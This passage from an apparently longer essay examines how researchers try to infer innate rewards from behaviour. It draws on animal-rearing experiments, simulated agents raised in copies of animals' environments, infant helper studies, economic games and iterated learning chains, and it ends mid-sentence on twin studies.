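This predisposition affects what the animal comes to believe, or how quickly it learns, and is not itself a reward. But an observer who assumes that animals learn equally well about every cue could mistake it for one. If rats avoid the flavor after a single illness but keep drinking beside the flashing light, the observer might infer that they innately dislike the flavor or enjoy the light. To infer innate reward from learned behavior, the observer therefore also needs to know about innate biases in learning.

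The evidence that these biases are inborn is less direct than the evidence about salt. Garcia and Koelling's rats had been eating for months, and in ordinary life food causes stomach trouble much more often than lights do. Some of the bias could have come from that experience.

### Needs that an experimenter cannot switch on

The salt experiment shows that one known outcome has an unlearned value in one bodily state. It works because an experimenter can teach an animal where to find something, then create a need for it that the animal has never felt. Few needs can be tested this way. Dayan and Berridge note that even fullness is hard to make new to a rat, because rats already eat while fairly full at the end of a long meal.

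Innate social rewards are even harder to identify this way. Isolation makes many animals seek company, and neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to the need for it. But isolation takes time, and the animal can learn during it what being alone is like. A young mammal also gets milk, warmth and company from its mother, so by adulthood it has had many chances to learn that company leads to other rewards. If an animal seeks company more after isolation, this shows that the value of company depends on the animal's state, but that value may still have been learned.

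There is no known deficit that an experimenter could induce for approval, status or fairness. An experimenter can't make the man whose religion forbids shellfish need other people's approval, or give him so much of it that he temporarily stops caring about it. Even if that were possible, his response wouldn't show which part of the value of approval and disapproval he had learned, because he has experienced both since childhood.

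## Raising animals with controlled experience

The animals in the experiments on salt and devalued food had experiences before the experiments began. An experimenter who raises an animal can control what it experiences before a test. If a chick hatches in the dark and approaches the first face it sees, it can't have learned from other faces that faces are good to be near.

Some cause of the chick's movement toward the face must then be innate, but it need not be a reward. The chick may be born with a tendency to notice faces, to see them more clearly than other patterns, or to learn about them faster. Any of these could lead it to approach the face, even if its innate reward function contains nothing about faces.

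### From what is the animal isolated?

Konrad Lorenz and other ethologists raised animals away from their own kind to find out what the animals would do without an example to follow. In the best-known case, goslings hatched in an incubator followed Lorenz around. According to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), such goslings attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, in this case Lorenz's boots. Ethologists call this imprinting. The goslings seem to have inherited a readiness to follow something rather than a liking for boots.

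*The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* describes Lorenz's view that instinctive behavior is rigid and that experience does not modify it as the animal grows up. Daniel Lehrman attacked this view in 1953. The psychologist Gregory Kohn recounts how tense relations were when American psychologists met European ethologists in Paris the next year to discuss instinct.

Lehrman's main objection to isolation experiments was that they remove only some experience. The important question, Lehrman wrote, is "From what is the animal isolated?" A chick in an egg is alone, but the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had observed that its heartbeat pushes its head up and down, which might be a first step toward pecking. Lehrman also cited rats that grew up with nothing to pick up or carry and failed to build nests when they later got nesting material.

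The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt repeated the rat experiment and noticed that the original rats had been tested in an unfamiliar cage, where rats tend to explore. In their home cages, some inexperienced rats built nests at once. An animal can therefore fail to show a behavior for reasons other than lack of experience. Lorenz later argued that isolation can show that a behavior is unlearned but can't show that it is learned, because an isolated animal may fail to perform it due to poor health or fright.

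Lorenz never gave up the division between innate and learned, but many ethologists softened their claims. *Comparative Psychology*, a review from the years after the dispute, reports that "innate" had come to mean whatever an animal brings to a set of observations without an obvious chance to have learned it, and that calling a behavior innate in this sense "merely sets a problem".

The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb showed how easily an experimenter can overlook an experience. Ducklings that hatch in an incubator and have never heard a duck will approach a loudspeaker playing a mallard mother's call rather than one playing a chicken's. But ducklings start calling before they hatch, and they hear themselves and their neighbors through the shell. Gottlieb muted some embryos by operating on the vocal organ and isolated them from other eggs. After hatching, these ducklings no longer chose the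 mallard call reliably. Recordings of ducklings' calls restored the preference if the recordings varied in speed as real calls do. Muted ducklings that heard a chicken's call instead could come to prefer the chicken's call.

The ducklings had never heard their mother, so they couldn't have learned to like her call that way. The early calls may have tuned their hearing, or they may have shaped the preference itself. A duckling that can't tell two calls apart can't prefer one of them, even if it has an innate reward for being near the right one. One could test which explanation is right by rewarding muted ducklings with warmth for choosing one of the two calls. If they learned the task easily, they could hear the difference, and their lack of preference would be due to motivation.

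### Faces and living motion

Chicks can hatch in complete darkness and walk within hours, so an experimenter can control everything they have seen. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) tested 765 chicks once each. They placed each chick in an 80-centimeter runway with a screen at each end and timed how long it stayed near each screen over six minutes.

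Each screen showed 13 moving points of light. In one display, the points followed the joints of a walking hen. Chicks spent more time near this display than near points that moved at random or a frozen hen figure that turned as a rigid object. If chicks merely approached anything their eyes could group into a single object, the rigid figure should have attracted them as well.

The chicks liked a walking cat just as much as the hen, so their preference was not specific to hens. They also had an equal liking for a "scrambled hen", in which each point kept its own movement but started from the wrong place. Vallortigara and colleagues conclude that chicks approach the kind of motion that vertebrates make, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others don't. This preference could lead a chick to a predator such as a cat, but the first large animal a chick sees in nature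 is usually its mother.

Chicks also have a preference for heads. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, review experiments in which chicks that had never seen a bird preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box. They liked the fowl's head on a box as much as the whole fowl, and a stuffed duck or polecat as much as the fowl. They preferred the intact fowl to a box covered with randomly arranged pieces of fowl skin, so texture alone did not explain the preference. Rosa Salva and colleagues then showed chicks a human face beside an image with the same colors and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, and the chicks approached the face.

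Some of these preferences appear only after a chick has had some experience, though not of faces. In one study, the preference for the fowl emerged two to five hours after the chicks had moved about, been handled or heard a mother's call. In another, it appeared a day after chicks had imprinted on the red box. Vallortigara and colleagues put their chicks on a slow treadmill in the dark for half an hour before the test, because earlier work had found such activity crucial. The preference is innate, since a chick can't learn what a hen looks like from a treadmill in the dark, but a chick kept perfectly still might never have shown it.

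It is less certain that the chicks find faces and living motion rewarding. Rosa Salva and colleagues discuss a theory in which an inborn mechanism called CONSPEC directs attention to any oval with three dark blobs arranged in a triangle, and a second mechanism then learns to recognize individuals. On this theory, a chick could turn toward faces by reflex, as people turn toward a loud noise without enjoying it. It would then imprint on its mother because it had been looking at her.

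If seeing a hen is rewarding, a chick should learn a new action that makes the hen appear. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found in 1969 that inexperienced chicks and ducklings learned to step on a pedal that switched on a flashing light, so at least some sights are rewarding to them before imprinting. If a chick learned to press a pedal to see a walking hen, a reflex alone could not explain it, but an inborn expectation that hens lead to warmth could.

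In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed chicks pairs of hens depicted by moving lights. Females preferred hens facing each other to hens standing back to back, while males had no preference. Zanon and colleagues had expected this sex difference because male chickens have weaker social motivation. If males can tell the two kinds of pairs apart as well as females can, motivation is the more likely explanation, but the choice test alone doesn't establish that they can.

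There may also be no single reward behind this behavior. Eye-like spots can draw a chick toward a face, but *Origins of Knowledge* mentions that they can also make chickens freeze, as if a predator were near. In a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort, described in Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals*, young animals combine several weak inborn biases, which helps them avoid false alarms. A biologist who found a strong attraction to hens might then be measuring the sum of several small attractions, none of them specific to hens.

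### Fear of snakes but not of flowers

Wild-born rhesus monkeys are terrified of snakes. An observer who saw only wild monkeys would probably conclude that their innate reward function penalizes being near a snake. But most laboratory-raised monkeys will reach over a toy snake for food without hesitation. They can quickly learn the fear by watching another monkey react fearfully to a snake. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether they would learn to fear other things as easily.

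The researchers filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the film into two versions. In one, the monkeys seemed afraid of a toy snake, and in the other they made exactly the same movements in front of artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after, the researchers put a toy snake or some flowers in an open box and timed how long each monkey took to reach over them for a treat. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage.

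The monkeys that had seen fear of snakes became slow to reach over a snake and showed more distress. Those that had seen fear of flowers reached over flowers as quickly as before. The flowers were bright enough to notice, since they were more brightly colored than the snakes, at least to human eyes. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about as fast when videos of flowers signaled food as when videos of snakes did.

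A second experiment used 20 monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each monkey saw fear of one toy and calm behavior toward the other:

| What the monkey saw | Fear of the crocodile afterwards | Fear of the rabbit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the crocodile, calm with the rabbit | Yes | No |
| Fear of the rabbit, calm with the crocodile | No | No |

The bottom row rules out one form of innate fear, in which monkeys are born with a fear of reptiles that stays dormant until something frightens them, much as walking on a treadmill brings out a chick's preference for hens. The monkeys in that row saw a crocodile and a badly frightened monkey on the same tape and did not come to fear the crocodile, so the fright had to be paired with the reptile to produce the fear.

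The results are consistent with monkeys having no innate penalty for snakes or crocodiles, only an innate readiness to learn about them. In the simplest model of such learning, each frightening trial corrects a fixed fraction of the monkey's prediction error. The tapes contained 144 frightening trials, 12 in each of 12 sessions, and learned fear usually leveled off by the fourth session, after 48 trials. If fear of snakes was 90 percent complete by then, and fear of flowers was less than 10 percent complete after all 144, the fraction would be about 5 percent per trial for snakes and less than 0.08 percent for flowers. Monkeys would then learn about snakes more than 60 times as fast as about flowers.

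The monkeys would still need something unpleasant to learn from. In another series of experiments, Mineka and Cook found that watching a frightened monkey was distressing, at first even for observers that couldn't see the snake. The innate reward function might therefore penalize seeing fear in others, while everything specific to snakes lies in the learning rules. But the observers may have learned earlier in life that another monkey's fright is a sign of danger.

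Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, propose an evolved system for both fear and fear learning that responds most readily to ancient dangers when the situation is already unpleasant. This is close to saying that snakes have an innate penalty that applies only in unpleasant situations. The experiments with videos can't easily distinguish such a penalty from fast learning, because both predict fear only after a snake has appeared together with something frightening.

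Lehrman's question applies here too. The monkeys had never encountered snakes, flowers, crocodiles or rabbits, but they had probably spent years around other monkeys, and being used to harmless fur might make a furry toy harder to fear. Cook and Mineka also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of snakes preying on rhesus monkeys, and even less of crocodiles doing so. They suggest testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, and seeing whether rhesus monkeys learn to fear turtles, which would never have hunted them.

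### Songs that recover over generations

Young male zebra finches copy the song of an adult male. A male that grows up without hearing an adult male's song still sings, so the drive to sing does not depend on a tutor. But his song is abnormal, with an irregular rhythm and drawn-out or noisy notes. This evidence alone would suggest that the birds inherit the urge to sing and learn everything about the melody.

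Fehér and colleagues (2009), in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, let such isolates become tutors. Some taught a single pupil in a soundproof box, and another founded a colony whose members never heard a normal song. The pupils copied their tutors but altered some of the unusual features. When these pupils became tutors, their own pupils altered the songs further in the same direction, and within three to four generations the songs were close to those of wild birds.

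This could happen even if each pupil had only a weak bias. Suppose each pupil keeps 60 percent of the difference between its tutor's song and a typical one. The first pupil's song is still clearly abnormal, but after four generations only 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, of the difference remains. Psychologists use chains of human learners in a similar way to reveal weak biases.

The chain shows the direction of a bias but not its source. Pupils may find typical songs more rewarding to produce. But a pupil whose only innate reward is for matching its memory of the tutor could change songs in the same direction if it heard or remembered the typical parts better, or if its vocal organs made short, clear notes more easily than long, noisy ones. In the colony, females could also have encouraged some songs over others, but that can't explain the changes in boxes that held only a tutor and a pupil. Recordings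 of the dopamine neurons that respond to a bird's own singing could help separate reward from the other explanations.

Raising the bird in isolation also hid part of what it had inherited. The isolate's song lacks features that later generations reliably add, because those features appear only when a bird has a song to copy.

### Maternal care that mice can learn

A mother's care for her young seems clearly innate. When a mouse pup is outside the nest, its mother carries it back, and most mothers do this with their first litter. Females that have never given birth often ignore such pups.

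In *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, Carcea and colleagues (2021) housed such females with a mother and her litter and filmed them for days. The mothers sometimes herded the other female toward the nest, and many of these females began to retrieve pups. Females also learned to retrieve pups by watching a mother do it through a transparent barrier, but not when the barrier was opaque.

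Observers therefore learn little about how an animal came to carry pups back to the nest by watching it do so. A new mother has been through the hormonal changes of pregnancy and birth, while her companion may have learned the behavior from her. Inverse reinforcement learning would assign both animals a reward for having pups in the nest.

It is also unclear what the companion learned. She may have come to value pups, lost her fear of them, or learned that she could carry a crying pup. Watching a mother activated neurons that release oxytocin, a hormone that makes the hearing part of a female mouse's brain respond more strongly to pups' cries. So she may have had an innate reward for quieting pups all along, and begun to act on it only once her brain responded more strongly to their cries.

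Monkeys depend on company even more. Harry Harlow found that many female rhesus monkeys raised without mothers neglected or attacked their own first infants. But these monkeys had grown up badly disturbed in many ways, so their failure doesn't show that normal monkeys learn mothering from being mothered. Lorenz had pointed out this problem with using isolation to show that something is learned.

### Raising artificial agents beside animals

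In all these studies, a biologist has to guess how an animal with a given innate reward would have behaved after the same upbringing. Researchers can check the guess by building an agent with that reward and raising it in a copy of the animal's environment.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, did this with chicks. The chicks had hatched in darkness and lived alone in a chamber with two screens, where for a week the only object they saw was a single virtual one that rocked back and forth. The researchers then built the chamber in a video game engine and put agents in it with a simple body, a camera and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents got no reward for approaching the object. They were rewarded only for novelty, which the researchers defined in three ways, with 104 agents for each. After training,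 they offered chicks and agents a choice between the familiar object and a blank screen:

| Learner | Time near the familiar object |
|---|---|
| Chicks | 88% |
| Agents rewarded when they failed to predict what they would see next | 67% |
| Agents rewarded for views that a trained network couldn't match to a random network's output | 59% |
| Agents rewarded for views unlike earlier ones | 50% |

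An agent that ignored the object would score 50 percent. All the chicks imprinted, compared with 37 percent of the agents. The chicks were also much better at recognizing the object from new angles. When the other screen showed an unfamiliar object, 87 percent of chicks reliably preferred the familiar one, but only 5 percent of agents did.

Chicks could still be driven by novelty, despite the agents' failures. How a learner turns out depends on its reward, how it learns, its body and its experience. Matching the environments helps to control for experience, though the agents still chose where to look and so saw different things. An agent's failure could also come from its reward, how it learns or its body. Pak and colleagues suspect the agents' memory and decision-making more than their vision.

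A follow-up shows how misleading such a failure can be. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) gave agents a reward at each step equal to the fraction of their view that the object filled. Nearly all of these agents imprinted, as chicks do. But when the researchers changed the background, no type of agent recognized the object reliably, while the chicks had no trouble. Bigger networks, memory, a simulated retina, ten times more training and vision networks pretrained on large image collections made no difference.

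Someone who ran only the test with new backgrounds might have rejected this reward, even though the problem seems to be in how the agents learn. But passing the imprinting test doesn't show that it is the chick's innate reward. Genes can't specify which object a researcher will put on a screen. A chick might instead be born with a reward for whatever stands out from its surroundings, and in a chamber with only one object the two rewards are practically the same.

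Different rewards can also pass the same test. In McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, the animals were young zebrafish, which gradually start to swim in groups. Earlier researchers had described this with a rule. When a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns to the first side is

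p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2

where p is the share of the time it pays attention to company. In real zebrafish p rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with three fish on its left and none on its right therefore turns left 77 percent of the time, while a six-day-old is practically tossing a coin.

McGraw and colleagues raised artificial fish together, using four different curiosity rewards, none of which included a term for other fish. All four types came to swim in groups, and p reached at least the adult value in each. They also preferred fish of the color they had grown up with, as real zebrafish do. This is probably because other fish are the least predictable things in a bare tank, so a curious fish keeps them in view. When the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength, the preference for familiar fish weakened.

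McGraw and colleagues' simulations show that social behavior doesn't require a special mechanism in such a tank, and they infer that evolution would not have needed to produce one. But an innate reward for company could produce the same groups, and real fish could have one. The four curious types already show that grouping can't identify a unique reward.

More detailed comparisons can still rule out some combinations. When all its companions are on one side, a real zebrafish is as likely to turn toward one fish as toward three, but the artificial fish were more likely to turn toward three. That preference happens to match a rule for sticklebacks. The artificial fish also tended to swim in a line, while real fish swam both in lines and side by side. This difference probably reflects the artificial fish's bodies, which had a single eye at the front. In a talk, Samantha Wood (2026) likewise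 attributed the abilities of such agents partly to the structure of their bodies.

Changing an animal's upbringing rules out more explanations of its behavior. Curious fish that McGraw and colleagues raised alone later showed little or no interest in groups. An animal with an innate reward for company should seek it out even after growing up alone, provided it can recognize company. The dark-hatched chicks preferred a walking hen within minutes of first seeing one, before they could have learned that hens are interesting.

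According to *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), curious agents imprint only if the researchers later switch off their learning, because otherwise they keep looking for something less predictable. Switching it off is reasonable, since in many animals such learning slows or stops after a period in early life. But it means that the agents' lasting attachment comes from a limit on learning as much as from the reward.

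Chicks chose the hen over the random points of light, even though the hen's steps repeated every 23 frames and the random points never settled into a pattern. A chick that only wanted unpredictable sights should have preferred the random points. This is evidence that the simplest forms of curiosity don't fully account for what chicks are born with. However, a chick rewarded for improving its predictions could still lose interest in the random points, because it can never learn to predict them.

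## Infants, cross-cultural comparison and other human evidence

Researchers who study innate reward in humans cannot ethically raise a child alone in the dark to see what it would want, so they test newborns, compare societies, pass patterns along chains of people and compare twins.

We cannot tell whether a behavior is innate or learned just from how widespread it is. Adults everywhere keep their hands out of fires, but they had to learn to do so. The pain of a burn is innate, and people learn to avoid flames because fire causes that pain wherever they live.

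Differences in behavior don't show that the underlying reward is learned, either. Suppose all people have the same innate reward for pleasing others. Guests in one village might still please the cook by finishing everything on their plates, while guests in another leave a little to show that there was plenty. Some differences are also innate. For example, people inherit different versions of a taste receptor, so some find broccoli bitter while others hardly notice the bitterness.

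To infer an innate reward from a universal behavior, researchers have to rule out that everyone learned the same thing. The most direct way is to test people before they could have learned it.

### Newborns

In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that newborns, typically nine minutes old, turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a pattern with the same features scrambled. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) cites several later studies in which newborns looked longer at faces than at scrambled faces.

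This preference may not be specific to faces. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion found in 2004 that a scrambled face held newborns' attention as well as a normal one if most of its features were in the upper half. A bias toward top-heavy patterns would usually lead a baby to look at faces, since two eyes sit above one mouth. Like the chicks that approached faces, the baby may also be acting by reflex, without finding the sight rewarding.

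Better evidence of reward comes from babies who act to get an outcome. In 1980, DeCasper and Fifer gave ten newborns a pacifier that controlled a tape recorder. Each baby heard either its mother or another woman, depending on how long it paused between bursts of sucking. Eight of the ten adjusted their pauses in the direction that produced their mother's voice. The voice was therefore rewarding, but the babies must have learned to recognize it, probably in the womb, because genes can't specify how a particular woman sounds.

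Taste provides the best evidence for an innate reward in humans. In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner observed how newborns reacted to tastes before their first feeding. They relaxed their faces and sucked when they tasted sugar, but gaped when they tasted bitter quinine. Newborns have had little chance to learn that bitter things are bad, although they have some experience of flavors from swallowing amniotic fluid in the womb.

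### Helpers and hinderers

Some psychologists have proposed that babies are also born with a liking for those who help others. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes trying and failing to climb a hill. Then either a second character pushed it up or a third pushed it down. When the infants could reach for the helper or the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. They had no clear preference when the characters pushed an object that didn't seem alive.

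Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so infants might simply like whichever character they had seen just before the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber's eyes mattered. They pointed uphill in the original show, so infants could tell where it wanted to go. With the eyes fixed uphill, infants preferred the helper even without any bouncing.

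Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce a related study, in which 75 percent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) describes a repeat of the hill study that used animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of the 32 infants chose the helper.

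Hamlin then helped organize a much larger test. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. When the climber seemed alive, 49.3 percent chose the helper. When it was a lifeless object, 55.9 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 percent. With about 300 infants in the first condition, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 44 to 55 percent, which allows for a small preference but rules out one as large as the original, at least with these videos.

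Frank (2024), who took part in the project, points out in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* that all these infants saw the same set of videos. The videos may, for example, have been too fast. Frank thinks the original finding may have been wrong, or researchers may not know how to produce the effect reliably. The second explanation would also be a problem for the theory, because experts had designed the videos specifically to produce the effect.

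Results pooled across all the studies are more favorable. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants, estimates that 64 percent prefer the character who helps, comforts others or acts fairly. It found no evidence of publication bias, but effects were smaller in larger studies, which could also happen if small studies that found no effect tended to stay unpublished. Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, estimated 58 percent for studies where infants chose by hand. An experimenter would need 224 infants to detect a preference of that size reliably. Live shows had larger effects than films.

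If the true rate were 64 percent, 26 or more of 28 infants would choose the helper in only about one in 2,000 experiments. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between 2007 and the later average. Either the original show conveyed helping unusually well, or something else in the procedure influenced the infants' choices.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), the latest study with older infants, found a strong effect. Infants watched online videos in which a bear dropped a ball, and one rabbit returned it while another ran off with it. Of the 24 infants, 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit, which received 61 percent of looking time on average. In a second experiment, one of the two rabbits acted out of character one time in five, and the more helpful rabbit's share fell to 54 percent, which was not reliably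 above half. People are seldom as consistent as the first pair of rabbits, so even a real preference for helpers might do little to guide a baby in daily life.

An eleven-month-old has also been fed many hundreds of times by helpful people, so it may have learned to value having helpers nearby. Geraci and colleagues therefore tested babies who were about five days old. The babies watched two looping films side by side. In one, a gray ball moved partway up a slope and slid back, and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed the gray ball to the bottom.

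| Films | Looking at the first | Looking at the second | Babies who looked longer at the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching or avoiding another ball | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Approaching or avoiding a lifeless ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Pushing a lifeless ball up or down | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

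The babies can't have learned much about helping in five days, and the repetition makes a chance result less likely. But each group was small, and the repetition had no control with a lifeless ball, because Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns. In the first helping experiment, the preference also appeared only in the first of two one-minute trials, and in that trial the control group preferred the opposite film, in which the ball went down.

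Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the babies may have responded to how well the two balls' movements matched, without understanding that one was helping. Longer looking is also hard to interpret. Woo and colleagues took it as a sign of preference when the two rabbits stood side by side, but as a possible sign of surprise when a rabbit changed its behavior. Many infant studies rely on the surprise interpretation. The newborns' longer looking could therefore come from a reward, an inborn expectation or a bias in attention. Letting babies suck a pacifier to switch on one film or the other would better test whether they find helping rewarding.

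### Offers of money

Researchers can also compare people whose experiences differ. Economists often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

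In 2005, Henrich and colleagues reported on games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for stakes of about a day's wages or more. People did not consistently behave as this selfish model predicts in any of the 15. But the average offer in the ultimatum game ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected low offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

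Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. Individuals' age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how they played. This suggests that the differences between societies come largely from how people live.

They don't have to be differences in reward. Take two proposers who each have ten coins to divide and care only about how many they keep. They live in different societies and have different beliefs about which offers people accept:

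| Offer | Coins kept if accepted | First proposer's expected coins | Second proposer's expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% × 5 = 5.0 | 100% × 5 = 5.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 80% × 6 = 4.8 | 100% × 6 = 6.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 60% × 7 = 4.2 | 100% × 7 = 7.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 20% × 9 = 1.8 | 100% × 9 = 9.0 |

The first offers half and the second offers one coin, although their rewards are identical. An observer who ignored their beliefs would call the first fair-minded.

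Economists can remove the fear of rejection with the dictator game, in which the other player has to accept. But the proposer may still worry about what the experimenter or the neighbors will think. People also interpret games in their own ways. The Orma of Kenya recognized a game about contributing to a common fund as harambee, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. Their contributions may reflect what they had learned to do in such collections more than how much they value the other players' income.

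Responders' choices are easier to interpret because a responder knows exactly what accepting or rejecting will bring. Someone who turns down two coins must value something about refusing more than the coins. They may have an innate dislike of unfair treatment, or they may have a learned concern about looking weak that persists even when the experimenter promises that nobody will find out.

### Children and candy

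If societies differ because of what people learn, children from different societies should become less alike as they grow up. Blake and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In each pair, one child decided whether to accept a division of candy between the two or reject it, in which case neither got any.

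By middle childhood, children in all seven societies had come to reject a split that gave them one candy and the other child four. Children in only three of the societies, Canada, the United States and Uganda, also came to reject a split that gave them four and the other child one, and they did so at later ages.

A formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt shows how different these two refusals are. In their model, a person's reward is

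own share − α × (how much more the other gets) − β × (how much more oneself gets)

where only one of the two differences applies at a time. Rejecting everything gives a reward of 0. A child who rejects one candy against four must have 1 − 3α < 0, so α is above 1/3. A child who rejects four against one must have 4 − 3β < 0, so β is above 4/3. But with β above 1, a child who was ahead would be happy to throw candies away one at a time, since each would cost 1 and narrow the gap by 1. Few children probably have this taste. It seems more likely that those who gave up four candies also cared about looking fair to the child across the table, and the formula has no term for that.

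A dislike of getting less than others is therefore a better candidate for an innate reward than a dislike of getting more. But children everywhere compete with siblings and playmates, so they may all learn not to let others take more. The dislike also doesn't seem to govern adults' choices everywhere, since the Machiguenga accepted small shares. However, they played anonymously for a day's wages, while the children played face to face for candy.

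House and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013 when they compared six societies. Young children's willingness to share when it left them with less was much the same in all six and fell with age. In middle childhood the societies diverged, as children began to behave more like the adults around them. The late divergence is good evidence that children learn from their community. The early similarity is weaker evidence of innateness, because the lives of three-year-olds differ less between societies than the lives of adults do.

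These findings also fit a child who at first shares only for caregivers' praise but later finds sharing itself rewarding, like the simulated agent that kept going to the green square. The age at which societies diverge doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Chains of learners

A bias too weak to notice in one person may become clear when a pattern passes through many people. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 what happens in the long run if the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they combine what they hear with a prior (how probable they thought each possibility was beforehand).

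Suppose each person in a chain hears one rhythm from the person before, decides whether it was meant to be even or swung, and taps a rhythm for the next person. Everyone starts with a prior of 60 percent for even. The tapping is noisy, so a rhythm sounds as intended only 80 percent of the time.

Someone who hears an even rhythm gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the possibility that it was meant to be even and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the possibility that it was meant to be swung. The probability that it was meant to be even is therefore 0.48/0.56, or 86 percent. If the rhythm sounds swung, that probability is 0.12/0.44, or 27 percent. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners choose each rhythm with the probability they assign to it. If the first tapper intends a swung rhythm, the second person chooses even 39 percent of the time, the third 53 percent and the fourth 57 percent. The probability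 of choosing even approaches the prior of 60 percent, whatever rhythm the chain began with.

To see why, suppose that intended rhythms already occur in proportion to the prior. Then 86 percent of the people who tapped an even-sounding rhythm intended it to be even. The next learners who hear such a rhythm choose even with the same probability, and the same reasoning applies to rhythms that sound swung, so the proportions stay the same across generations. As long as every intended rhythm can eventually lead to every other, the chain will reach these proportions from any starting point.

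The result depends on how people choose. If they always pick the more probable answer, they will copy what they hear whenever their prior for even is between 20 and 80 percent, and the chain will spend half its time on each rhythm. A prior of 30 percent then looks the same as one of 70 percent. Above 80 percent, everyone always chooses even, so a prior of 81 percent looks the same as complete certainty. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths showed in 2007 that weak biases can produce strong regularities in this way. To infer the strength of a bias, an observer therefore needs the right assumption about how people choose, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

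Jacoby and McDermott used such chains in 2017 to compare people in the United States with the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon. Each participant heard a repeating pattern of three intervals with random lengths and tapped along. The computer then played back what they had tapped as the next pattern. After a few rounds, both groups had drifted toward rhythms with simple interval ratios, such as 1:1:2, but the groups favored different ratios.

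Jacoby and colleagues extended this to 39 groups in 15 countries in 2024. Every group favored some rhythms with simple ratios, but the strongest preferences differed between groups, often in line with the local music.

The proof shows that a chain reveals the prior, but not where the prior came from. An adult's prior is shaped by everything they have heard. The zebra finch colonies that recovered normal song began with a bird that had never heard it, while the people in these experiments had grown up with music. The differences between groups very probably come from culture. The shared preference for simple ratios may be innate, or it may come from hearing music, most of which uses such ratios.

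Hannon and Trehub found in 2005 that North American six-month-olds noticed changes in both Western and Balkan rhythms, while twelve-month-olds had difficulty with the Balkan ones unless they had recently listened to similar music. Cultural experience can therefore change which rhythmic differences infants notice within their first year. Testing younger infants would reduce this influence, but it can't remove the effect of what they heard before birth.

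Even if a preference for simple-ratio rhythms is innate, it need not be a reward. People might perceive or remember these rhythms more accurately, or find them easier to tap. A chain combines all these influences into a single bias.

### What twins can show

Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more in some trait, genetic differences probably contribute to it. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences, is

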